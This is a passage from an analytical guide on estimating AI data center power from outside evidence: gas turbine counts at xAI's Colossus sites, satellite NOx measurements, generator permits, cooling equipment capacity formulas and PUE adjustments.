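Suppose a site has 20 Solar Titan 130 mobile turbines, a model common at xAI's sites. Each has a nameplate capacity of 16.48 MW, for a total of 330 MW. However, the Mississippi Commission on Environmental Quality's *Agreed Order*, a July 2026 settlement with xAI's subsidiary MZX Tech, lists the model's expected local output as only 13 MW. Turbines also need regular maintenance, so a site that depends on them can't plan to run every one all the time. If two of the 20 are spares, dependable output is 18 × 13 = 234 MW, 29% less than the nameplate total, though the number of spares is usually a guess.

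Identifying a turbine's model can be harder than counting turbines. When the Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), a nonprofit, complained to the county health department about the turbines at Colossus 1, it could count them in satellite images from the company Planet. SELC's *Letter to SCHD re xAI operating without permits* (2024) explains that anyone standing at the property line could read the make and model of the larger turbines. But SELC couldn't identify 14 smaller ones. One report described them as 2.5 MW units, which would give a total of 35 MW, but the total would be 70 MW if each produced 5 MW.

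The number of turbines at Colossus 1 then became a public dispute. xAI applied in January 2025 for a permit to run 15. On April 9, SELC had an airplane photograph the site and counted 35. Memphis's mayor responded that only 15 of them were running. According to SELC's *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI*, a second flight on April 24 carried a thermal camera, and its images showed more than 30 in operation. The county approved the 15 turbines in July, and xAI removed the rest. FAS counted 12 in the satellite image from October. (FAS dates the permission for 15 to 2024, but SELC asked the county for permits that August and learned that there were none.)

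When estimating facility power, the role of the turbines matters as much as their number. In April 2025 the site had at most 150 MW from the grid, and the turbines were running as a main source. By July their role had changed. The Greater Memphis Chamber, a business association, described the 15 permitted turbines as a secondary emergency backup. In September, *xAI's Colossus 2* (Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025) estimated that Colossus 1 had about 240 MW of rented turbines. Adding this to 300 MW of grid power would give 540 MW, but the site could probably draw little more than 300 MW. Thermal images can help distinguish the two roles, since a backup turbine should be cold on an ordinary day.

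Batteries can cause the same double counting. Canary Media's *xAI has quietly built a massive battery at its Memphis data center* counted 720 Tesla Megapacks, each about the size of a shipping container, in a satellite image taken in July. The batteries can deliver a lot of power for a few hours, but they must first be charged from the grid or the turbines.

### A power plant across the state line

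The first difficulty at Colossus 2 was finding the power supply. By late August 2025, Ontiveros and colleagues could count 119 chillers beside the building, enough to cool roughly 200 MW of equipment, but saw no substation or turbines on the site. xAI had put the turbines at a former power plant about 1.5 kilometers away, across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Power lines and a bank of batteries showed that the two sites were connected. An analyst who looked only within the property boundary, or asked only the Memphis utility, would have concluded that the building had almost no power.

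There was no air permit to consult either, because Mississippi treated turbines on trailers as mobile sources, which need no permit in their first twelve months on a site. Outsiders therefore had to count the turbines themselves. Ontiveros and colleagues reported seven 35 MW turbines operating in September 2025 and about 460 MW installed or under construction. Earthjustice's *60-Day Notice of Intent to Sue xAI, Southaven, Mississippi* listed at least 27 turbines and 495 MW in February 2026. In July, Stanciuc (2026) reported a count of 59 from regulators' emails in *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted*.

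These figures can be checked against the July settlement. Its appendix lists all 69 temporary turbines then at Southaven, with the model, nameplate capacity, expected local output and arrival date of each. The right-hand columns of the table give totals for the turbines that had arrived by each date.

| Date | Outside figure | Turbines on the state's list | Nameplate | Local output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
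| September 2025 | about 460 MW (Ontiveros and colleagues) | 18 | 405 MW | 364 MW |
| February 2026 | 27 turbines, 495 MW (Earthjustice) | 27 | 576 MW | 505 MW |
| Early July 2026 | 59 turbines (Stanciuc) | 60 | 1,506 MW | 1,432 MW |
| Mid-July 2026 | none | 69 | 1,776 MW | 1,702 MW |

Both turbine counts were almost exactly right, and Earthjustice's capacity figure was within 2% of the expected local output. The September figure was higher than the list supports, perhaps because it included turbines still under construction. The assumed rating of 35 MW may also have contributed, since the largest turbines on the list are 30 MW. Any turbine that left Southaven before July 2026 would be missing from the list, which weakens the comparison.

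Outdated counts cause more error than miscounting. The plant's expected output more than tripled between February and mid-July, so an accurate winter figure would have been far too low by summer. The settlement also sets a retirement date for every turbine. Twenty-seven must stop by the end of 2026, which would cut local output by 505 MW to 1,197 MW. xAI has a permit for 41 permanent turbines to replace the temporary ones. Adding up the temporary turbines, the permanent ones and Musk's gigawatt from TVA would count some of the supply twice.

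Even 1,702 MW is too high for a summer afternoon, because the commission's figures for local output assume an air temperature of 59 °F. Hot air is thinner, so a turbine commonly loses 10% or more of its output on a 95 °F day, just when the data center needs the most cooling.

The site also did not need all of its installed capacity. Gauld, Varon and colleagues, whose study is discussed next, cite an estimate that computing at Colossus 2 required nearly 1 GW in July 2026. Cooling would add perhaps 20% to 40%. The remaining capacity must have been spare or intended for chips that had not yet arrived. In mid-July, nine of the 69 turbines had been on site for less than a week.

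### Measuring the exhaust from orbit

The number of turbines at a plant shows the most power it could generate, and the exhaust gives some indication of how much it does generate. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (Gauld, Varon and colleagues, 2026) measured pollution from the Southaven plant with TEMPO, a NASA instrument that observes the United States every hour from a fixed position above the Earth. Nitrogen oxides (NOx) form when fuel burns at high temperatures. TEMPO measures the amount of one of them, nitrogen dioxide, in the column of air above each patch of ground. Each patch is 2 by 4.5 kilometers, large enough to contain the whole power plant.

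The first step was to compare nitrogen dioxide levels in April to July 2025, before the plant started, with those in the same months of 2026. The average within 10 kilometers had risen by 50%. Winds were about 15% weaker in 2026, too small a change to explain the increase. Monitors in the chimneys of a nearby TVA power plant recorded only about 20 kilograms of NOx an hour in both periods, which left the turbines as the remaining explanation.

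To turn the increase into an emission rate, Gauld and colleagues rotated each hourly image to line up the wind, because the plume blows in a different direction each day, and then averaged the images over two weeks. They subtracted the city's normal pollution, using images from before the turbines arrived. Then they added up the extra nitrogen dioxide along a line across the plume (in kilograms per meter) and multiplied by the wind speed (in meters per second) to get the kilograms crossing the line each second. They multiplied this by 1.38 to account for the nitrogen oxides that TEMPO doesn't detect.

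The team tested the method on seven American power plants with chimney monitors. Its estimates were too low by a factor of 1.78 on average, so the team multiplied its satellite estimates by 1.78. For the period after February 2026, this raised the estimate from 489 to 870 ± 165 kilograms an hour. The uncertainty combines the error in the correction (68) with the variation between two-week periods (150). TEMPO first detected the plume in December 2025, at 530 ± 220 kilograms an hour, and the rate peaked in August at about 1,250 ± 235.

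The permit for the 41 permanent turbines implies a total of about 47 kilograms an hour, so the measured average was 19 ± 4 times as high. Most of the temporary turbines lack the catalytic equipment that the permanent ones must have. This is strong evidence of pollution, because the excess is far larger than the uncertainty and the calibration used plants with known emissions.

Satellite measurements of NOx are a much weaker measure of how much electricity the turbines generate. Gauld and colleagues derive an emission intensity of 0.93 grams of NOx per kilowatt-hour by dividing 870 kilograms an hour by 933.5 MW, the average *installed* capacity of the turbines without catalysts. That equals the emissions per kilowatt-hour generated only if those turbines ran at full power all the time. The satellite data would also fit turbines that averaged half power, with an output of 467 MW and a true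 intensity of 1.86 grams.

The figure does give a rough upper limit on power output. The turbines can't have generated more than their capacity, so the true intensity was at least 0.93 grams per kilowatt-hour if the emission estimate is right. At that intensity, August's 1,250 kilograms an hour would correspond to about 1,340 MW. The turbines without catalysts had a capacity of about 1,540 MW by then, so some were probably idle or running below full power. Turbines also tend to emit more per kilowatt-hour at part load, which would lower the limit further. However, the uncertainty in the August rate is 19%, which is larger than the gap between 1,340 and 1,540 MW.

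The trend over time is more informative than any single reading. Emissions rose later than installed capacity, which Gauld and colleagues take to mean that only part of the fleet was running. This lag is independent evidence against counting all installed turbine capacity as power in use. Thermal images, such as the drone footage of Southaven in Floodlight's *A different set of rules*, can show which turbines are hot on a given day, but the satellite data cover a whole year.

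The method will work at fewer sites as pollution controls improve. Emissions at the permitted rate of 47 kilograms an hour would be too faint for this analysis to detect, even with all 41 turbines running. The plume was visible because only 14 of the 69 temporary turbines had catalysts in July 2026.

### Backup generators and air permits

Most data centers keep diesel generators for outages. In satellite images they appear as pale, narrow boxes in evenly spaced rows along the walls of the main building. Unlike cooling units, they have no large fans on top. An image with 50-centimeter resolution is usually sharp enough to count the generators, but it won't show their power ratings.

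The rating often comes from an air permit. Diesel engines pollute even during their monthly tests, so American regulators generally require a permit before a company installs dozens of them. The permit documents list the number of generators and the capacity of each. Epoch AI finds that the applications often include blueprints, the number of buildings planned, the address and the owner's name. Large gas turbines that stay in place need permits too. Mississippi's permit for Southaven divides the 41 turbines into three groups by model, with an hourly emission limit for each.

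Suppose a permit lists 48 diesel generators of 3 MW each, for a total of 144 MW. If the design includes one spare for every five generators in use, 40 of them carry the load, and the site's peak is about 120 MW. That would power about 46,000 GB200 chips. An image can make the estimate more current. If it shows only 24 generators in place, the finished part of the site probably needs about 60 MW.

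Permits sometimes give the engine's horsepower instead of the generator's electrical rating. One horsepower is 0.746 kW, and the generator loses a few percent turning motion into electricity, so a 4,400-horsepower engine drives a generator of roughly 3 MW. The emission limits in a permit are less useful because they depend on how many hours a year the regulator lets the engines run, which has little to do with the size of the data center.

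The total capacity of a data center's backup generators used to be a good estimate of its peak load. Customers expect a bank or an online store to work through a power cut, so operators needed enough generators to run every server and the cooling. Epoch AI finds that generator capacity still often matches peak power, but warns that it is sometimes much lower, and that this is increasingly true of the largest AI data centers.

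The likely reason is that AI training can tolerate an interruption. The software regularly saves its progress, and after an outage the run resumes from the last save. Losing an hour of work now and then may cost less than buying and maintaining several hundred diesel engines that almost never run. The operator still needs backup for storage, networking and enough cooling to shut down safely. An outage is more disruptive for chips that answer users' questions, but the operator may be able to send those requests to another site.

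A count of diesel generators misses backup power from other equipment. Colossus 1 has gas turbines for emergencies, and a site that makes its own power may install a few extra turbines as backup.

Treating backup capacity as peak load can therefore give an estimate that is far too low. For a 1,000 MW training site with 200 MW of diesel generators, it would be too low by a factor of five. A substation or turbine count makes the mistake easy to catch, since the errors in either are much smaller than that. When neither is available, cooling equipment is the better check, because servers can run without backup power but not without cooling.

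## Estimating heat removal from chillers and cooling towers

Nearly all the heat from a data center's chips leaves through equipment outside the building or on its roof. An analyst can estimate IT power from how much heat this equipment can remove, without utility records or a value for PUE. The analyst identifies the type of cooling unit, counts the units, and estimates the capacity of each from its size or its fans. Identifying the type matters most, because two units that look alike in a satellite image can differ severalfold in how much heat they remove.

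### From the chip to the outside air

According to Epoch AI, in most new AI data centers, liquid coolant picks up heat in a metal plate on top of each chip and passes it to the building's water loop. ASHRAE's *Energy and Thermal Efficiency*, guidance from an American society of heating and cooling engineers, recommends liquid loops for AI data centers whose racks routinely exceed 50–120 kW. Fans cool the parts in the racks that have no plate, and that heat usually ends up in the water too.

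The water then has to lose its heat outdoors. In an air-cooled chiller, the water passes its heat to a refrigerant, a compressor squeezes the refrigerant until it is hotter than the outside air, and fans pull air across the coils that hold the refrigerant. Because of the compressor, the chiller can make water colder than the outside air.

A dry cooler has similar fans and coils but no compressor. Water runs through its coils, so the water can never get colder than the air. An air-cooled condenser is the outdoor part of a chiller whose other parts are elsewhere, and its coils contain refrigerant.

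In all this air-cooled equipment, the heat removed each second equals the mass of air passing the coils in that second, times the specific heat of air (about 1 kilojoule per kilogram per °C), times the rise in the air's temperature. If a fan moves 6 kilograms of air a second and the coils warm it by 10 °C, the air carries away about 60 kW of heat.

An evaporative cooling tower sprays warm water over a porous filling while a fan moves air through it. Some of the water evaporates, which cools the rest. Evaporation absorbs so much heat that a tower can remove several times as much heat as a dry cooler with the same floor area. Towers usually serve water-cooled chillers, which generally stand indoors, according to FAS.

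A water-cooled chiller passes its heat to a cooling tower, so an analyst who can see both should count the capacity of only one. Air-cooled chillers don't need a tower, so at Colossus 1, which has both air-cooled chillers and cooling towers, the two capacities should be added together.

### Telling the units apart

| Unit | Appearance from above | Visible guide to capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Air-cooled chiller | Long box with a grid of small fans | Number of fans |
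| Dry cooler or air-cooled condenser | Almost the same as a chiller | Number and size of fans |
| Cooling tower, fan on top | Large block with one or more very large fans | Fan diameter or floor area |
| Cooling tower, fan at the side or bottom | Metal grid on top, often with pipes beside it | Floor area |

Cooling towers with fans on top are the easiest to recognize, because the fans are several meters across. Chiller fans are much smaller, with a standard diameter of 0.9 meters according to the fan industry association AMCA (2025). A fan of that size spans three pixels in an image with a resolution of 30 centimeters per pixel and less than two at 50 centimeters. Images at 50 centimeters are sharp enough for counting generators but not chiller fans. FAS found that the fans on air-cooled chillers are generally distinct only at resolutions better than 30 centimeters.

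Image resolution also limits how precisely the larger fans can be measured. A 5.5-meter tower fan spans about 18 pixels at a resolution of 30 centimeters per pixel. A one-pixel error changes the measured diameter by 5% and the calculated fan area by 11%. At 50 centimeters per pixel, the same error changes the area by almost 20%.

The best commercial satellites barely reach a resolution of 30 centimeters, so analysts use aerial photographs where they can get them. Epoch AI's published close-ups of chillers in Abilene and cooling towers in Omaha come from Vexcel, which photographs the ground from airplanes. Few such images exist for places like China, where an analyst may have to estimate capacity from a unit's outline alone. Epoch AI sometimes uses drone video to determine what type of cooling a site has.

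### From fans to IT power

Manufacturers publish the capacity, dimensions and fan layout of their products, so an analyst can learn from data sheets how size relates to capacity. Epoch AI fitted regression models to the specifications of hundreds of products. The inputs are the type of cooling, the number of fans, their diameter and the floor area of the unit, with one model for air-cooled chillers and another for cooling towers. The rest of the calculation is:

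IT power = capacity per unit × number of units / cooling overhead

Epoch AI's methodology lists the inputs but gives no coefficients. It cites similar work on cities, *Estimating cooling capacities from aerial images using convolutional neural networks* (*Applied Energy*, 2023). That study trained a neural network to find cooling units in aerial images of Freiburg, Germany, and estimated the capacity of air-cooled condensers from the number of fans and that of cooling towers from the fans' diameter. In an industrial district with an estimated 205 MW of cooling, the network found 88% of the capacity, and 88% of its detections were correct.

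Two years later, the same research group applied an improved version to New York. Barth, Menberg and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the cooling demand of Manhattan using aerial images*, published the full formulas, with floor area in square meters:

| Unit | Capacity in kW | Products used |
|---|---|---|
| Air-cooled condenser | 53.3 × fans | 527 |
| Packaged rooftop unit | 7.0 × floor area + 12.2 × fans − 19.4 | 145 |
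| Cooling tower, fan on top | 130.5 × floor area | 634 |
| Cooling tower, fan at the side or bottom | 132.6 × floor area | 325 |

The formula for condensers also covers air-cooled chillers, since the condenser is the part with the fans. (Rooftop units are self-contained air conditioners, common on small commercial buildings.)

Each chiller at Abilene has 24 fans, so its capacity by this formula would be 24 × 53.3 = 1,279 kW, or about 1.3 MW. This is close to the 1.7 MW per chiller implied by the earlier estimate that 119 chillers at Colossus 2 could cool roughly 200 MW.

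Suppose an image shows 60 chillers of the Abilene type around a building, with a total capacity of about 77 MW. Dividing by a cooling overhead of 1.1 gives 70 MW of IT power. A GB200 chip needs 2.09 kW of IT power (1.2 kW times the combined overhead of 1.74), so the building could support about 33,000 chips.

Counting fans adds very little error to the capacity estimate. Across all the images in their test set, Barth and colleagues' software came within 1% of the correct total capacity for air-cooled condensers when miscounting was the only possible source of error. Most of the error comes from the relation between size and capacity. At a research campus in Karlsruhe, they compared their estimates for 36 chillers with the known capacities. The estimated total was 7.7% too high, the estimates for individual chillers were off by 18.5% on average, and those for chillers above 400 kW were all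 within 25%.

Heat removal was harder to estimate for cooling towers. For 596 towers in Manhattan with a combined registered capacity of 2.3 GW, the estimated total was 23% too high and the average deviation was 48%. The formula generally overestimated the largest towers, those above 16 MW, so it may be least reliable for equipment of the size that data centers use.

Across a whole city, such errors largely cancel out. Barth and colleagues put the uncertainty at about 50% for a single building in Manhattan but only 2% for the whole borough. Errors cancel much less across the units in a data center, because those units are usually all the same model. If the formula's estimate is 30% too high for one of 60 identical units, the estimate for all 60 together is also 30% too high.

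### The cooling overhead

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from sources other than the IT equipment. An analyst can estimate it using the rule of thumb in SemiAnalysis' *Datacenter Anatomy Part 2 Cooling Systems* that cooling typically uses 60–80% of the electricity that doesn't go to IT equipment. The remaining 20–40% goes to electrical losses, lighting and offices.

A building with 100 MW of IT power and a PUE of 1.25 uses 25 MW of non-IT electricity. Electrical losses, lighting and offices account for 5 to 10 MW of that, most of which turns into heat indoors. The cooling equipment must therefore remove about 105 to 110 MW of heat, an overhead of 1.05 to 1.10. The true value may be slightly higher because some pumps and fans also release heat inside the building, or lower because some transformers stand outdoors.

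A wrong guess about the overhead has little effect on the estimate. In the example with 60 chillers, raising the overhead from 1.05 to 1.15 lowers the estimate from about 35,000 chips to 32,000.

Cooling tower ratings need an additional correction because a tower removes the heat from the chiller's compressor as well as the heat the chiller takes out of the water. A chiller's rating covers only the heat from the water, so the industry uses a different unit for each. A ton of chiller capacity is 12,000 British thermal units (BTU) an hour, or about 3.5 kW, and a tower ton is 15,000 BTU an hour, or about 4.4 kW. An analyst who treats a tower's full capacity as heat from the building could overestimate IT power by 25%.

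### Google's towers in Omaha

Epoch AI illustrates its tower model with a building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska. The building has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters in diameter. From these measurements, the model calculates a capacity of 210.5 MW, or 15 MW per fan.

Epoch AI compared this with a permit document that lists a flow of 144,480 gallons of water a minute. By industry convention, each tower ton corresponds to 3 gallons a minute, so the capacity is:

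144,480 / 3 × 4,396 watts = 211.7 MW

The two results differ by less than 1%, but the permit figure covers twice as many towers. NDEE's *Fact Sheet for OP25S2-008* (2025), a draft document from Nebraska's environmental regulator, lists 14 towers in two buildings. Each tower has two cells (sections with their own fan), and each cell handles 5,160 gallons a minute, so all 28 cells handle 144,480 gallons a minute. The seven towers at one building handle half of that, 72,240 gallons a minute, equivalent to about 106 MW, which is half of what Epoch AI's model gave.

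Other evidence favors the lower figure. Epoch AI's own page on the site, *Google Omaha*, estimates 79 MW of IT power per building, which would be hard to reconcile with 210 MW of cooling. NDEE lists 34 large backup generators and seven smaller ones for the first building, with the fuel each engine burns. If they turn 38% of the fuel's energy into electricity, they can supply about 113 MW. That is enough for 79 MW of IT equipment and its cooling, but not for a building that produces 200 MW of heat.

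Fan size also helps in estimating a cell's capacity. By Barth and colleagues' formula, a 15 MW cell would cover 115 square meters, so a square cell would be nearly 11 meters wide. That seems too wide for a 5.5-meter fan. A square cell with half the capacity would be about 7.6 meters wide, which is more plausible.

Even 106 MW is 1.34 times the estimated IT power, well above a normal cooling overhead. Compressor heat could explain most of the difference, since converting from tower tons to chiller tons reduces the figure to 85 MW, or 1.07 times the IT power. A spare tower could explain almost as much, since with one of the seven in reserve, the other six could remove 91 MW, or 1.15 times the IT power. The permit and the image don't show which explanation is right.

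The permit doesn't measure heat directly either. Three gallons a minute equals one tower ton only if the tower cools the water by 10 °F. If Google's towers cooled it by 20 °F, the same flow would carry twice as much heat, and Epoch AI's 210.5 MW would be correct. The generators make this unlikely, but a flow rate still needs to be checked against a second source.

Epoch AI describes its estimates as near-perfect in the two cases where it obtained the true cooling capacity. If Omaha is one of those cases, the tower model has less support than that description suggests.

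Permits can also give an early indication of a site's later phases. In July 2026, Nebraska proposed to allow 24 more two-cell towers at the Omaha site, according to *Westwood Solutions LLC*, a public notice from the state's Department of Water, Energy, and Environment. (Westwood Solutions is the company name on the site's permits.) If the new cells have the same flow as the old ones, they would add 363 MW of tower capacity. At the first two buildings' ratio of tower capacity to IT power, that would serve about 270 MW of IT power. Epoch AI expects the site to have five buildings and projects 237 MW for the last three. The two figures are reasonably close, assuming the 24 towers are meant for those three buildings.

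### Why the same unit can remove different amounts of heat

Epoch AI warns that a unit's true capacity can be anywhere from half to twice what its model predicts, depending on operating conditions, although it reports smaller errors in practice. The error at Omaha is at the edge of this range.

Temperature is the main reason that cooling towers that look the same in an image can remove different amounts of heat. A tower can't cool water below the wet-bulb temperature, which is the lowest temperature that evaporation can reach in the surrounding air. If the wet-bulb temperature is 25 °C, water arriving at 35 °C is 10 °C above that limit, and water arriving at 45 °C is 20 °C above it. The tower can remove more than twice as much heat from the 45 °C water, because the difference is twice as large and hotter water also evaporates faster.

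Climate also affects how much heat the equipment can remove. Dry air has a lower wet-bulb temperature than humid air, so a cooling tower in Nevada can remove more heat than an identical one in Tennessee on an equally hot day. An air-cooled chiller loses capacity as the air gets hotter. Operators have to plan for the hottest days of the year, so a site in Arizona needs more chillers per megawatt than one in Wisconsin. A regression based only on the equipment's dimensions can't account for climate, but an analyst who knows the location could adjust for it.

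Data centers also buy more cooling units than they need, in case some fail. Barth and colleagues note that many data centers have one more chiller than the load requires, but that nobody without inside knowledge can tell how much of the equipment is backup. Counting a spare as active raises the estimate by 17% if it is one of seven units, but by less than 2% if it is one of 60. Stationary fans don't reliably reveal the spares, because an operator can run every unit at reduced speed.

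The table shows how these uncertainties would affect the estimate for the building with 60 chillers.

| Assumption | Cooling capacity | IT power | GB200 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula correct, no spares | 77 MW | 70 MW | 33,000 |
| Formula correct, 10 chillers spare | 64 MW | 58 MW | 28,000 |
| True capacity half the formula's | 38 MW | 35 MW | 17,000 |
| True capacity twice the formula's | 154 MW | 140 MW | 67,000 |

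The use of larger fans may cause another error. AMCA reports that fans 1.5 meters in diameter and larger have become more popular for data centers. A 1.5-meter fan has 2.8 times the area of a 0.9-meter fan, so it would move about 2.8 times as much air at the same air speed. Barth and colleagues' formula for condensers uses the number of fans but not their size, so it would greatly underestimate the cooling capacity of a site with the larger fans. Epoch AI's list of inputs includes fan diameter, but its published chart for air-cooled chillers relates capacity only to the number of fans.

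### Condensers mistaken for towers

Using the wrong type of model can cause a larger error than any of these. When Epoch AI first analyzed Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, it mistook the large fans outside for cooling towers. The cooling tower model gave an estimate of 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Epoch AI later learned that the fans were part of air-cooled condensers.

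Epoch AI's *Frontier data center power* estimates that Colossus 2, the largest AI data center in the world in June 2026, had 946 MW of IT power. A single building in Wisconsin would have had more than one and a half times as much.

The size of the error makes sense because evaporation removes much more heat. By Barth and colleagues' formula, a standard 0.9-meter condenser fan removes about 84 kW per square meter of fan. The flow rate in the Omaha permit implies about 318 kW per square meter for a tower fan. Part of that is compressor heat, so in a fair comparison a tower fan removes three to four times as much heat as a condenser fan of equal area. Dividing 1.5 GW by three or four gives roughly 400 to 500 MW. This correction is rough, but the result is much closer to the 321 MW that Epoch AI estimates for Microsoft's other Fairwater site, in Atlanta.

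Epoch AI caught the mistake because the answer was absurd. If the building had been a quarter of the size, the tower model would have given about 375 MW, which is plausible for a large AI data center. Checking for visible water vapor, a water supply or a permit that lists cooling towers would help prevent such mistakes. A second estimate based on the substation or the generators would also help, because it wouldn't depend on how the site gets rid of heat.

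### Amazon's buildings without visible fans

Some data centers have no obvious outdoor cooling equipment to count. Amazon's standard building, for example, has no visible fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips. Epoch AI's cooling model doesn't cover this design. Amazon can manage without large chillers partly because its racks have a lower power density than Nvidia's latest systems. Epoch AI expects the design to become less practical as chips draw more power.

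For now, this is a serious gap in the method. Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, was the largest AI data center in Epoch AI's figures from June 2025 until Colossus 2 overtook it a year later. It had an estimated 910 MW of IT power by March 2026. For Amazon sites with the standard design, analysts have to rely on other evidence, such as generator permits. The plans for one data center in the project that includes New Carlisle list 238 emergency generators. The buildings are at least easy to recognize, and Epoch AI confirmed that a site in Mississippi belonged to Amazon by comparing it with one in Indiana.

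Barth and colleagues' method misses buildings cooled with lake water and cooling units under roofs, so they treat their count of cooling systems as a minimum. An analyst should do the same at a data center where some cooling equipment may be hidden, since a site with no visible chillers may still contain chips.

### Warm water and the 2026 chip systems

The amount of cooling equipment needed per megawatt also depends on how warm the chips' cooling water can be. Older data centers cooled their servers with chilled air, which usually required water much colder than summer air. Liquid that flows through a cold plate on the chip can be far warmer. Nvidia designed its 2026 Vera Rubin systems to accept water at 45 °C. Outside air is cooler than that almost everywhere, so a dry cooler can supply the water without a compressor.

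A modeling project at NC State University sorts liquid-cooled data centers by the temperature of their coolant. The possible systems range from chillers with cooling towers to dry coolers, with water-side economizers in between. A water-side economizer is a heat exchanger that lets a cooling tower cool the water directly when the weather allows, so the chiller can stay off.

To see the effect on the number of fans, suppose a site has to remove 100 MW of heat on a 35 °C day, each dry-cooler fan moves 6 kg of air per second, and the coils warm the air halfway to the temperature of the incoming water.

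| Water returning from the racks | Hottest day | Heat per fan | Fans for 100 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 °C | 35 °C | 45 kW | 2,200 |
| 55 °C | 35 °C | 60 kW | 1,700 |
| 55 °C | 25 °C | 90 kW | 1,100 |

Raising the water temperature by 5 °C reduces the number of fans needed by a quarter, and a cool climate reduces it further. For an air-cooled chiller, Barth and colleagues' coefficient of 53.3 kW per fan would give about 1,900 fans. Applying that coefficient to dry coolers would underestimate the heat by about 40% in the cool climate and overestimate it by 18% at the site with 50 °C water.

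Telling a dry cooler from a chiller is therefore important, but it is difficult because both are boxes with rows of fans. A chiller also needs room for a compressor, which may be visible in a drone photograph or listed in a permit. The chip system is a limited guide, because an operator whose chips accept 45 °C water may still install chillers for the hottest days, for air-cooled equipment in the same building, or for a future tenant with different chips. If the chillers can handle the full heat load, the usual formula still applies, even when their compressors rarely run. If they handle only part of it and dry coolers handle the rest, the analyst has to estimate the two groups separately.

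## Power usage effectiveness and the step from facility power to IT power

An analyst can estimate facility power from a load request, a substation or a row of turbines. Dividing that estimate by the peak PUE removes the power used for cooling and other overhead, leaving the IT power. Almost all published PUEs are annual averages, but this conversion needs the PUE on the worst day of the year.

PUE is a site's total energy use divided by that of its IT equipment, so it can't go below 1. Under the international standard, both figures have to come from a full year of meter readings, not design values, according to IES's *Designing for the Other 99.9% of the Year* (2026). Servers, storage, network devices and the workstations that staff use to run the site count as IT equipment, and everything else is overhead. At a PUE of 1.2, each kilowatt-hour the IT equipment uses comes with 0.2 kWh of overhead.

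### Where the overhead goes

Cooling usually accounts for most of the overhead, about 60–80% by the rule of thumb used earlier. Chiller compressors use the most electricity when they run, more than the fans that blow air across the outdoor coils or the pumps that circulate the water.

Most of the rest is lost in converting and distributing electricity. An uninterruptible power supply (UPS), which keeps the servers running on batteries until the backup generators start, turns some of the power passing through it into heat. Transformers and cables also lose a small amount, and lighting uses very little.

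Zhang, Masanet and Wang (2026), in *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling*, modeled how low PUE could go. For every 100 MW of IT power, their best-practice design loses about 1 MW in the UPS and 0.5 MW in distribution, and uses 0.5 MW for lighting. Cooling adds 5 or 6 MW, for a PUE of 1.07 to 1.08. This requires very efficient equipment. A UPS that was 95% efficient instead of 99% would lose more than 5 MW, about as much as the design uses for cooling.

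### From the annual average to the peak

A chiller needs more electricity to remove the same heat when the outside air is hotter. Suppose a building has 80 MW of IT equipment and another 4 MW of electrical losses and lighting, so its cooling system has to remove 84 MW of heat. The table shows how the ratio might change with the weather.

| Weather | Electricity for cooling | Whole site | Site / IT |
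|---|---|---|---|
| Cold, compressors off | 4 MW | 88 MW | 1.10 |
| Mild, 8 MW of heat removed per MW | 10.5 MW | 94.5 MW | 1.18 |
| Hottest day, 4 MW of heat removed per MW | 21 MW | 105 MW | 1.31 |

This site might report an annual PUE of 1.17, but its owner has to secure 105 MW. Dividing 105 MW by 1.17 would give 90 MW of IT power, which is 12% too high.

The gap between average and peak PUE varies a lot between designs. IES, which sells simulation software, describes a large air-cooled design for a hot, humid climate with an annual PUE of 1.34 and a peak of 1.53 (the article also gives 1.56). *Maximizing Compute Capacity in AI Data Centers* (Ren, Islam and Wierman, 2026) presents simulations of a highly efficient liquid-cooled site in Virginia and in Texas. Its annual PUE stays below 1.05, but the hourly figure often exceeds 1.15 in hot weather. These periods can last 5 to 12 hours a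 day for several months, so the site needs enough power to get through them.

Evaporative cooling lowers a data center's peak PUE. According to Ren and colleagues, Google told the European Commission that a data center in Central Europe can have a peak PUE of 1.10 with evaporative cooling but 1.35 without it. The 1.35 figure is for a well-optimized dry system that needs chillers in hot weather. Cooling towers in a satellite image are therefore a reason to use a lower PUE. But a site may lack the water to run them. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) finds that many American water systems can't meet the demand from data centers on the hottest days.

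Warmer cooling water can also narrow the gap, because the compressors run less often. Zhang and colleagues calculate that dry coolers could supply water at 49 °C for at least 99.5% of the year in every climate zone. At 45 °C, the temperature that Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems accept, they could do so on 77% of the world's land area. If the operator runs chillers during the remaining 0.5% of the year, which is the hottest 44 hours, the annual PUE barely changes, but the peak PUE can still be much higher.

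Dividing by peak PUE assumes that the operator installed only as many servers as the site can run on the hottest day. Ren and colleagues describe an alternative, not yet common, in which the operator installs enough servers to use all the power in winter and slows them down in summer. Batteries can also cover part of the peak, and so can tanks of chilled water filled when demand is low, as Masanet notes.

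In one of Ren and colleagues' simulations, a site in Austin has a peak IT load of 98.6 MW but is allowed to draw only 105 MW in total. With chillers running on days above 35 °C, the PUE would be 1.18 and the site could need up to 116 MW. It stays within its limit by spraying water into the incoming air or drawing on its batteries. An analyst who divided 105 MW by 1.18 would get 89 MW of IT power, about 10% below the site's peak IT load.

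### Published values

Google's *Growing the internet while reducing energy consumption* gives a fleet average PUE of 1.09 for 2025. Few operators match that. *Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 1.52, based on 644 responses to the Uptime Institute, which certifies and advises data centers. The average for respondents' largest sites was 1.45, and 23% of respondents worked at a site with a PUE below 1.3.

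The 1.52 is a simple average, so a small server building counts as much as a huge campus. *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (Uptime Institute, 2026) weights each site by its capacity and gets 1.36. *Large data centers are mostly more efficient, analysis confirms* (Davis, 2024) gives a weighted average of 1.47 and a simple average of 1.58 for the 2023 survey. The weighted average has fallen almost twice as much as the simple average since then, and it is the better guide to a large new site.

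AI data centers seem to have even lower PUEs. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which describes the method used for its older GPU cluster database, cites a US government laboratory's estimate that specialized AI facilities had an average PUE of 1.14 in 2023, compared with 1.43 for all American data centers.

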